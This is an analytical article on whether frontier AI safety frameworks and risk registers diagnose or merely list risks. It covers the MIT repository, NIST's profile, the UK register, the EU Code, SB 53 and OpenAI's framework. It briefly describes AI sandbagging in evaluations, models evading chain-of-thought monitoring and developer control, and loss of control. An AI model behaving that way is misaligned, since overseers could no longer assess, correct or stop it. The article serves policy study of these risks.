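# Do frontier AI safety frameworks diagnose risks or only list them?

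## Safety frameworks, risk registers and how to tell a diagnosis from a list

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks of its most capable AI models it assesses and what it does about them. "Severe" means harm on the scale of a biological attack, a cyberattack on essential services, or an AI system that its developers can no longer stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework work in much the same way. The company identifies an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for that ability, and commits to particular protections if a model has it.

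Governments, standards bodies and researchers also publish lists of AI's dangers. These are usually longer than the lists in safety frameworks, and many are risk registers, which are tables with one identified risk per row. A reader can learn from either kind of document which dangers somebody is watching, but will find it harder to learn which danger matters most, what would cause it, and where an extra month of work would do the most good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, includes how to prioritize such diverse risks among the key challenges for policymakers.

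### How a framework works

Each entry in a framework should be based on a threat model, which describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and under what conditions. One common threat model concerns a person with basic training in biology who wants to make a known pathogen but lacks expertise and laboratory experience. It sets out how much an AI model could make up for these gaps and which obstacles would remain. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three most common threat models were AI that helps people make biological weapons, AI that automates or strengthens cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself.

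The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability at which the framework requires further assessment or safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower a risk, such as refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, access limits, and security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run). The threshold and the safeguards together form an "if-then commitment". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example in which the "if" is a model that can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the "then" is stronger security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. If it is too high, the company may have to hold the model back.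 METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) adapt a stricter version of this mechanism from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company would first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It would then choose a measure of danger, such as a score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and a measure of how well the safeguards hold, such as the share of attacks that get past the filters. Once the danger score passes its limit, the safeguards would have to reach a matching standard, and the company would have to use a model of the risk to show why that standard keeps the residual risk low enough. Without that last step, the company has a threshold and a safeguard but no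 reason to think that the safeguard is sufficient.

Some companies measure marginal risk, which is the risk a developer adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. If several companies have equally dangerous models, each can truthfully report that it adds little risk even though the total is high. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

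In the biology case, a person wants to cause harm. Other threat models begin with misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims or habits its developers did not intend. The worst of these end in loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Misalignment and loss of control can both occur during internal deployment, when a company uses a model it built for its own work, including research. Internal deployment can come before public release or without it, so a framework that tests models only when a release is approaching will miss whatever goes wrong earlier.

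### Where the frameworks came from

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a "beta" Preparedness Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt such frameworks, and four more have joined them since. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). By December 2025, METR listed twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Williams and Freund gave the same total in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* in March 2026.

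Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice but have become a foundation for law. Williams and Freund trace their influence in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The EU act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Companies revise their frameworks often; Anthropic (2026), for example, has issued nine versions of its policy, and the latest, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026.

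### What a risk register records

Registers are a much older tool, common in engineering projects, cybersecurity and government. Each row names a risk and often includes scores for its likelihood and severity, and the name of its owner, the person responsible for it.

A risk's overall score is usually its likelihood times its severity. A risk with a 10% chance of happening in the coming year and a severity of 50 scores 5, and so does a risk with a 1% chance and a severity of 500. If the inputs are real probabilities and losses, the product is the expected harm, meaning the average loss over many repeats of the same year. Many registers use ratings from 1 to 5 instead, so the product gives only a rough order and can mislead. Some organizations add the severity to the product, so a rare disaster (likelihood 1, severity 5) scores 10 and a constant nuisance (likelihood 5, severity 1) scores 6.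 Multiplication alone would give both a 5.

After scoring its risks, an organization still has to decide which to address first. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats recording likelihood and impact as preparation for setting priorities. A separate guide by largely the same team, *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), explains how to weigh each risk against the organization's objectives and add the chosen response and its projected cost to the register.

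Some published lists are only catalogues, which aim to include every risk but don't rank the risks or explain how they affect one another. A diagnosis identifies which risks matter most, what causes them, how they affect one another, and where action would help most. For example, a doctor might trace a patient's fever, cough and chest pain to a single cause, pneumonia. A scored register falls between a catalogue and a diagnosis because it ranks risks but usually scores each one separately.

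### An invented example: three harms with a shared cause

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer faces three harms, A, B and C, each with a severity of 100. Each has a 10% chance of happening if the developer's evaluations and monitoring fail, and a 1% chance if they do not. That failure has a 10% chance of happening, and its direct harm has a severity of only 1, perhaps some wasted work and an awkward correction.

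The chance of harm A is then 0.10 × 0.10 (monitoring fails and the harm follows) plus 0.90 × 0.01 (monitoring works and the harm happens anyway), which is 0.019. Multiplying this by a severity of 100 gives a score of 1.9. The same calculation applies to B and C.

| Row in the register | Chance | Severity | Score | Expected harm saved by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 1.9% | 100 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
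| Harm B | 1.9% | 100 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Harm C | 1.9% | 100 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Evaluations and monitoring fail | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

A developer who addresses risks in order of score reaches monitoring last. But if monitoring never failed, the chance of each harm would fall from 1.9% to 1%. That would remove 0.9 for each of the three harms, plus monitoring's direct harm of 0.1, for a total reduction of 2.8. Eliminating harm A would remove only 1.9.

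The score column therefore omits criticality, which is how much of the total expected harm depends on a risk, including harm it causes by making other risks more likely. In the example, total expected harm is 5.8, of which about 48% depends on the monitoring failure and about 33% on harm A. Such shares can add up to more than 100% because part of the expected harm from A also depends on the monitoring failure. Funding work on A while underfunding monitoring would be a prioritization failure, in which a lesser risk gets attention or resources while a greater or more causal one does not.

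Separate scores also don't show how much the harms tend to occur together. If A, B and C were independent, all three would occur together in about one in 146,000 trials. With the shared cause, and no other link between them, all three occur together in about one in 9,900.

The table format does not cause these problems, because whoever keeps the register could count knock-on damage as part of the severity of a monitoring failure. Such a failure raises the chance of each harm by nine percentage points, which adds 27 to its severity, for a total of 28. At a likelihood of 10 percent, the failure then scores 2.8 and moves from last place to first. But someone must first work out what the failure leads to, and a form with one box for likelihood and one for impact does not require that.

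A bad evaluation is a plausible shared cause. Frameworks depend on evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a bad one can leave several safeguards switched off at once. According to Stelling and colleagues, this could happen if an AI system concealed its dangerous abilities during testing, a behavior researchers call sandbagging.

### A diagnosis can be wrong, and a list can be useful

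The case for fixing monitoring first depends on the assumed 10% chance of each harm when monitoring fails. If the true figure is 3%, each harm scores 1.2 and perfect monitoring saves only 0.7 in total, so the developer should address the harms directly. The two choices break even at 5.5%. Nobody has directly measured such a figure for a catastrophe that has never happened, and it is hard to tell whether an expert who guesses 10% is closer to the truth than one who guesses 3%. Cost could also change the answer, since perfect monitoring may be ten times as expensive as a good defense against harm A, or it may not be achievable at all.

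A causal account makes more claims than a list, and any of them can be false. A developer with a confident but mistaken diagnosis may take resources away from a real danger, while a plain list at least keeps that danger in view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity, prevalence and timing of emerging risks, which is some reason to be modest about such diagnoses.

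Lists are also better than diagnoses for some tasks. An auditor can use a long list to check that someone is responsible for every known danger, and a newcomer can use it to notice risks that specialists have stopped seeing. According to the same review, existing frameworks concentrate on a subset of risks and put less emphasis on some prominent ones, such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. That may be sound prioritization, given that the frameworks are about catastrophe, or it may be a blind spot, but a reader without a longer list to compare against would not know to ask which.

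A framework's format does not show whether it diagnoses risks or only lists them. A diagram full of arrows may be guesswork, and a company may have done months of unpublished analysis to arrive at a list of three threats. Readers can use the definitions of catalogue and diagnosis to know what to look for, but the definitions alone don't establish which of the two a given framework is, or whether its priorities are right.

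### Five questions for every case

A company can choose which risks to list by applying a stated test or by adopting the categories that everyone else uses. Agreement between companies is weaker evidence of a test than it seems because, as Williams and Freund note, many of them modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The lists also differ. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, whereas NVIDIA's adds manipulation and unlawful discrimination at scale. A test should also allow new risks to be added, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

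Many frameworks have levels, some with names such as "high" and "critical" and others with numbers. These usually grade how far a model has advanced within one kind of danger, rather than ranking different dangers against each other. A company can define four levels of biological risk and four of cyber risk without saying which of the two should get its next hire.

A diagnosis includes the causes of the risks and the dependencies between them. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its risk categories were "not necessarily independent" and were likely to interact, and it explained the grouping partly by operational efficiency. That is a reasonable way to divide work among teams, but a diagnosis would also include which categories make which others worse, and roughly by how much.

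Outsiders can most easily check whether the ranking steers safeguards, because the frameworks describe them. It is harder to check whether the ranking steers staff or computing power, because companies seldom publish budgets and headcounts. An outsider often has to infer priorities from what a company did when two of them conflicted. Outsiders can also check how commitments are worded. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development, and a ranking attached to such a phrase doesn't commit the company to anything.

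One test of a diagnosis is whether evidence changes it. A long version history shows only that the text has changed. Stelling and colleagues observe that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. A better sign is that the company can name in advance a result that would reorder its list. For the developer in the invented example, that result would be good evidence that each harm has a less than 5.5% chance of occurring when monitoring fails.

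## Published AI risk registers: MIT, NIST and the UK government

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of AI risks compiled from other people's classifications. Researchers led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collect these classifications, copy out their categories, and sort them under common headings.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered 17,288 records for *The AI Risk Repository* through database searches, citation trails and expert suggestions. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned which records were likely to be relevant, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. The first version listed more than 700 risks from these 43 documents. Later suggestions from experts added 31 more documents, and the March 2026 version lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

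The 1,725 entries cover far fewer separate dangers. Broad categories such as "privacy risks" and narrower ones such as leaks of sensitive information each count as entries, and a danger that many documents name appears many times.

The repository's domain taxonomy sorts entries by the kind of hazard or harm into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors and misuse, human–computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures and limitations of AI systems. These divide into 24 subdomains, such as fraud and competition between developers. The average source document covers only eight of the 24.

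### Sorting causes and tracing them

A second scheme, the "causal taxonomy", classifies each entry by whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The shares of entries in these categories have changed since the first version, whose figures come from MIT Sloan, the university's business school.

| Question | First version | March 2026 |
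|---|---|---|
| Who causes it? | AI 51%, humans 34% | AI 42%, humans 38%, both or unclear 21% |
| Is it intentional? | Yes 35%, no 37% | Yes 35%, no 35% |
| When does it occur? | After deployment 65%, before 10% | After deployment 62%, before 13%, both or unclear 25% |

The share for AI fell by nine points as the team added documents. These are percentages of entries, so they measure what people write about, and the drop does not show that AI systems became safer. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the right balance between risks before and after deployment would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which their review did not cover. They also suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards. That is a sensible way to match remedies to causes, but a regulator who split a budget 38 to 42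 between the two would be funding them according to how often people write about them.

The causal taxonomy also cannot record that one risk leads to another. If an engineer forgot to turn on monitoring for a released model and a patient trusted a chatbot's bad medical advice, both cases would get the labels "human", "unintentional" and "post-deployment", even though the missing monitoring could allow many other harms.

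Some of these links appear in the domain taxonomy's definitions. "Competitive dynamics" covers races between developers that increase the risk of releasing unsafe systems. "Governance failure" includes an inability to manage AI risks, and "lack of transparency" can prevent people from finding and correcting errors. All three make other items on the list more likely or harder to fix, but the list puts them on the same level as those items. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture the likelihood or severity of risks, or the interactions between them.

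### What happened when 272 experts ranked the list

Several members of the same team then tried to add the missing ranking in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 of them completed all three rounds.

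Experts rated only the subdomains they knew, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They rated each risk once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organizations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

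| Risk | Mean severity (1–5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five remained above 10% (three from the table, plus environmental harm and inequality) and none fell below 5%.

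Only 0.05 points separate first from fifth in the top five, and the order depends on the measure. Misalignment is outside the top five by mean severity, but its chance of catastrophe under business as usual was about 17%, well above the figure for false information. The mean treats the five severity levels as evenly spaced, even though "substantial" harm stops at 99 casualties and "severe" harm at a million deaths. A policymaker mainly concerned with catastrophe should therefore use the probabilities and put misalignment ahead of false information.

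The total depends even more on how the risks are connected. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%, the largest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. They also note that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

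Competitive dynamics is the hardest item to interpret. A race between developers would kill people mostly through the unsafe systems it produces. If experts counted those deaths here, they probably counted them again under dangerous capabilities. If they didn't, the score leaves out most of the danger of racing. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about ten points with mitigations, among the largest drops in the study, which may mean that racing is a good place to intervene. But risks that start higher also have further to fall, and the study cannot separate the two explanations because it did not measure how tractable each risk was.

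The absolute numbers may also be unreliable. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and earlier research found that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. When participants could choose three top concerns from the whole list, the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by that measure and twentieth by severity. The study is useful evidence of what informed people worry about, but much weaker evidence for funding the first risk ahead of the fifth.

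### NIST's generative AI profile

In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the Generative AI Profile, also known as AI 600-1, as a companion to its general AI risk guidance. The profile lists risks alphabetically, so their order does not reflect severity. Information that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons comes first, and intellectual property comes later, just before obscene and abusive content.

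NIST's generative AI profile is mainly a list of suggested actions. *Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, a summary of the guidance, counts 12 risks and over 200 actions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) counts over 400 actions. Either number is more than a small developer can handle at once. NIST acknowledges in its general framework that organizations must prioritize because their resources are limited, but leaves them to set the priorities.

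As Davis Wright Tremaine points out, the same action in the profile can apply to several types of risk, so a developer might begin with the actions that cover the most types. That would be a reasonable first pass for a company with no better information, but it would give an action against three minor risks priority over one that prevents a single catastrophe.

### The UK register scores risks but leaves AI unscored

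The UK's National Risk Register does rank risks. It is the public version of a classified government assessment, and the latest edition came out on July 14, 2026, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) page. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) explains that officials describe a reasonable worst case for each of 95 risks and score it from 1 to 5 on both likelihood and impact. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. A five-by-five matrix then shows all the risks.

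The UK government's risk grid does not include AI because it covers only acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually weakens security or the economy. Officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, make it worse. AI therefore has no score of its own, but it can raise the score of an acute risk such as a cyberattack.

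Wide likelihood bands can hide even that effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a cyberattack on data infrastructure has a likelihood of 5–25%. Suppose AI tools raised the true chance of such an attack from 6% to 24%. Expected harm would quadruple, but the likelihood score would still be 4. If AI did the same to several other risks, the register would not show the total increase, much as the damage from failed monitoring went unrecorded in the earlier invented example.

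The UK government deals with AI more fully in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a separate July 2025 document on 26 chronic risks. It maps how the risks affect one another and gives no probability scores, on the grounds that conventional probabilistic methods work less well for systemic, enduring risks. The page on AI has arrows to seven other risks: organized crime, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, harm to vulnerable people, and the dominance of a few technology companies.

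This is much closer to a diagnosis than anything in the MIT or NIST lists. The analysis also uses the map to suggest priorities. Weakened international institutions directly worsen more risks than anything else, so the government names them as a key problem to tackle. The dominance of large technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, while only two chronic risks affect it. Fixing other problems is therefore unlikely to reduce that dominance much, so it needs its own measures.

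The method counts connections without weighing them. An arrow from AI to a biological attack counts as much as one from technology companies to electronic waste, so the map does not show which cause matters most.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not directly answer a parliamentary question about whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control over AI. He said that the science department's own AI risk register includes such scenarios.

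### Cox's case against risk matrices

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of grids like the UK's. He observed that many organizations had adopted them although little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

The coarse cells of a risk matrix give very different risks the same rating. In the UK's matrix, a pandemic that makes up to half the population ill shares a cell with a failure of the drinking water supply. Both are rated catastrophic, with a likelihood of 5–25%, but the top impact band has no upper limit, so the matrix cannot show how much worse one might be than the other.

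A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. One example combines the UK's likelihood bands with invented loss bands: level 3 is £100 million to £1 billion, level 4 is £1 billion to £10 billion, and level 5 is above £10 billion.

| | Chance | Loss | Levels | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 24% | £950 million | 4 × 3 | 12 | £228 million |
| Risk B | 1.1% | £10.5 billion | 3 × 5 | 15 | £115.5 million |

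Risk B gets the higher score although its expected loss is about half of A's. A is near the top of both its bands and B is near the bottom of both, but the scores don't show where in a band a risk falls. An organization might still put B first because it could not survive a £10 billion loss. That would be defensible, but the organization should choose it deliberately rather than get it as a side effect of the scoring.

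*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox and colleagues that compares two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the first leak's severity would count as negligible, so it would be rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

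Errors of this kind are most common when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. Almost any matrix will correctly order two risks if one is both likelier and worse. If one is likelier but milder, the correct order depends on exactly how much likelier and how much milder it is, and the matrix loses that information by grouping values into bands. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains Cox's conclusion that a random ranking can be better than the matrix in such cases.

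A small example shows how that is possible. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a single cut at 0.5 between low and high, and the two always add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is high on one axis and low on the other, so the matrix rates it as medium, although likelihood times severity is only 0.065. A risk with 0.375 on both axes is rated as low, but its product is 0.141. Every low-rated risk in this example has a larger product than every medium-rated one, so the matrix ranks all of these pairs wrongly, while random guessing would rank half of them correctly on average.

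Lists of AI risks probably contain many pairs like this. Fraud using faked voices and images already harms people every day, usually on a modest scale, whereas an AI-assisted pandemic would be far worse but has never happened. If an organization drops the risks that are both rare and mild and deals with those that are both common and severe, likelihood and severity will be negatively correlated among the risks left on its register.

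UK officials also judge the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of other risks over five. A cyberattack with a 12% chance over two years scores 4. If its yearly chance stayed constant, it would have a 27% chance over five years, and an accident that likely would score 5. According to the guide, the periods differ because malicious threats change more quickly. That is a fair reason, but a reader who compares an attack with an accident on the same grid will underrate the attack.

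### The case for cataloguing

Cox's criticism of risk matrices doesn't apply to a plain list, because a plain list doesn't rank the risks. Leaving them unranked has some merit when 272 experts could barely separate their top five.

A catalogue also guards against omission. Peter Slattery, who leads the MIT project, told the university's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that decision-makers relying on incomplete overviews might "miss important concerns, and develop collective blind spots". His team found, for example, that risks from many AI systems interacting appear in only 7% of the documents, even though companies now deploy agents in large teams. An organization that started from a typical document would not consider these risks, even if it ranked the document's contents perfectly.

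Risk registers also provide a shared vocabulary, which experts need in order to rank risks. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean a model leaking its training data or a citizen's freedom from government surveillance, so two experts who rank "privacy" differently may be thinking of different things. The Delphi study could put the same questions to hundreds of people because the repository had already supplied 24 definitions. The study also inherited the repository's categories, including the overlapping ones for dangerous capabilities and weapons.

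Risk matrices can still be useful. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that they have many limitations but finds them effective for getting timely results in a workshop. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, take Cox's problem with negative correlation seriously but still grant that a matrix can promote useful discussion. A group may learn more from arguing about which cell a risk belongs in than from the score.

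Some preparation doesn't require a diagnosis. The UK Government plans for consequences that many risks share, such as disrupted essential services, and keeps stockpiles and response teams that would help whatever the cause. A broad list is enough for this kind of planning because it shows which consequences recur. The approach suits emergencies that leave a functioning government to respond, but it is much less reassuring for a loss of control over AI, where preventing the harm depends on knowing how it would begin.

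## Risks listed by law: the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and compliance documents

The European Union and California have attached legal duties to lists of AI risks that are much shorter than the MIT repository and NIST's profile, neither of which companies have to act on. Some of the largest developers now publish separate documents to show that they comply with these duties.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

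The EU AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to do this. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter over nine months. They assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

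Before a company that has signed the Code puts a model on the market, it has to work through these steps:

1. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, starting from broad types such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.
2. Write scenarios in which each risk could lead to harm.
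3. Model each risk, which means specifying the pathways by which the harm could come about.
4. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm, using model tests, incident data and other evidence.
5. Set tiers, which are measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.
6. Decide, with a safety margin, whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If they are not, the company must take measures such as withholding or restricting the model, add safeguards, and go back to the first step.

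Every signatory has to assess the same four compulsory risks, whatever its own analysis suggests about their importance, and the Code does not rank them. The search for other risks is open-ended. The company considers 37 possible sources of risk, from a model's ability to evade oversight to weak infrastructure security. It also considers whether a risk could trigger others, which is a large part of what criticality means. The ability to automate AI research is listed as a source and not as a compulsory risk, which makes sense if its main danger is that it brings on the other risks sooner.

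Scenarios and risk modelling are the parts of the Code that require causal analysis, so a company cannot produce them by copying a list. The next step, risk estimation, is less demanding because an estimate can be as coarse as "moderate" or a cell in a risk matrix, with the problems Cox found in matrices. The company must also judge the overall risk, but the Code has no method for combining the separate estimates. A signatory would not have to work out how much of the overall risk depends on a shared cause, such as failed monitoring.

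### What SB 53 covers and what it makes companies publish

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by how a model contributes to it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also materially contribute by doing one of three things:

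- giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, and lawful activity by the federal government.

These limits leave gaps. Thirty separate attacks that each killed 40 people would cause 1,200 deaths, but none would count as catastrophic. Manipulation is not on the list. The cyberattack clause applies only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it would appear to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a gang directed the model at every stage. A definition based on threat models would probably cover this attack, since the blackout would be just as bad as if the model had acted alone.

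SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each developer must publish and follow a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and risks from internal deployment. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

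SB 53 does not require scenarios, pathways or estimates of probability. It holds each company to a framework the company wrote itself, so a thin framework could comply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI rules up to June 2026, found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. The overlap between SB 53's list and the companies' own lists is therefore weak evidence that the lists are right.

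### What regulators can enforce now

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to about five to eight companies, according to Brookings, a US think tank. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the website TensorFeed. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

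Companies can be fined for breaching the EU's AI Act, and following the Code is a way to show compliance. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global annual turnover and the deadline for the systemic-risk duties as August 2, 2026. The Code gives the EU's AI Office unredacted access to each signatory's framework, much more than the public sees. But the experts who led the drafting of the Code thought the office needed many more technical staff, and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

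### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026. The document serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It covers the same four risks that the Code makes compulsory: cyber offense, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Much of the wording also matches. OpenAI's descriptions of the cyber and CBRN risks are nearly identical to the Code's, and its description of loss of control adds the crimes listed in SB 53. OpenAI presents the four categories as the result of its own analysis. It may well have done that analysis, but a company working independently would be unlikely to arrive at the same four categories in almost the same words. The Code requires an open-ended search for risks, but OpenAI's public document has no fifth category resulting from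 one.

The entries differ greatly in how much work is visible behind them.

| Risk | Tiers in the public document | Does OpenAI estimate probability and severity? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | 3 | Yes | In use |
| CBRN weapons | 3 | Yes | In use, with nuclear and radiological threat models still in development |
| Loss of control | 3 | Yes | Exploratory, except for self-improvement |
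| Harmful manipulation | None | Not yet | Exploratory |

The CBRN entry comes closest to a diagnosis. OpenAI gives priority to testing biological capabilities because biological threats could be more severe. It does less on nuclear weapons because an attacker would also need fissile material, specialized equipment and classified knowledge, and because nobody can fully study the problem outside classified settings. The middle CBRN tier covers models that give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids the main weakness of measuring marginal risk, which is that the baseline rises as competitors release stronger models.

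A model in the middle loss-of-control tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. Such a model might also hide its abilities in tests for other risk categories, such as biology or hacking. OpenAI treats a single capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do, but it does not explain how reaching this tier would change its interpretation of the cyber and CBRN results.

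OpenAI defines manipulation but goes no further, arguing that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand against risks such as influence operations. This is plausible, because the damage from a propaganda campaign depends on its accounts, audience and timing, which a laboratory test would not show. But monitoring can detect a campaign only after it has started, so it cannot help OpenAI decide whether to release the model.

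The Code requires tiers for all four compulsory risks and a probability estimate for every risk identified. A framework must also describe the safeguards needed at each tier and forecast when the company expects to exceed the highest tier it has reached. OpenAI's public document has no manipulation tiers, no safeguards matched to tiers and no forecasts. The full version may contain all of these, but an outsider cannot check whether OpenAI's tiers determine its safeguards.

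### Fifty deaths or thousands

OpenAI's legal document has a much lower threshold for severe harm than its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy the company still calls the foundation of its approach.

| Document | Human harm | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion |
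| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the voluntary threshold is 40 times higher than the legal one for deaths and 200 times higher for money. OpenAI also left serious injuries out of the figure it took from SB 53. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 500 would meet the law's threshold but not OpenAI's version of it. This omission may make little practical difference, because OpenAI describes the figure as included in its definition of systemic risk rather than as a strict minimum.

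An invented example shows how the choice of threshold could affect priorities. Suppose that each doubling of the minimum death toll halves the number of incidents that reach it. Only one in 40 of the incidents that kill more than 50 people would then kill more than 2,000. But if the worst possible incident killed eight billion people, these larger incidents would account for about 80% of the expected deaths. A company that treated every incident above the legal threshold alike would therefore spend most of its effort on incidents that account for only about 20% of the expected deaths.

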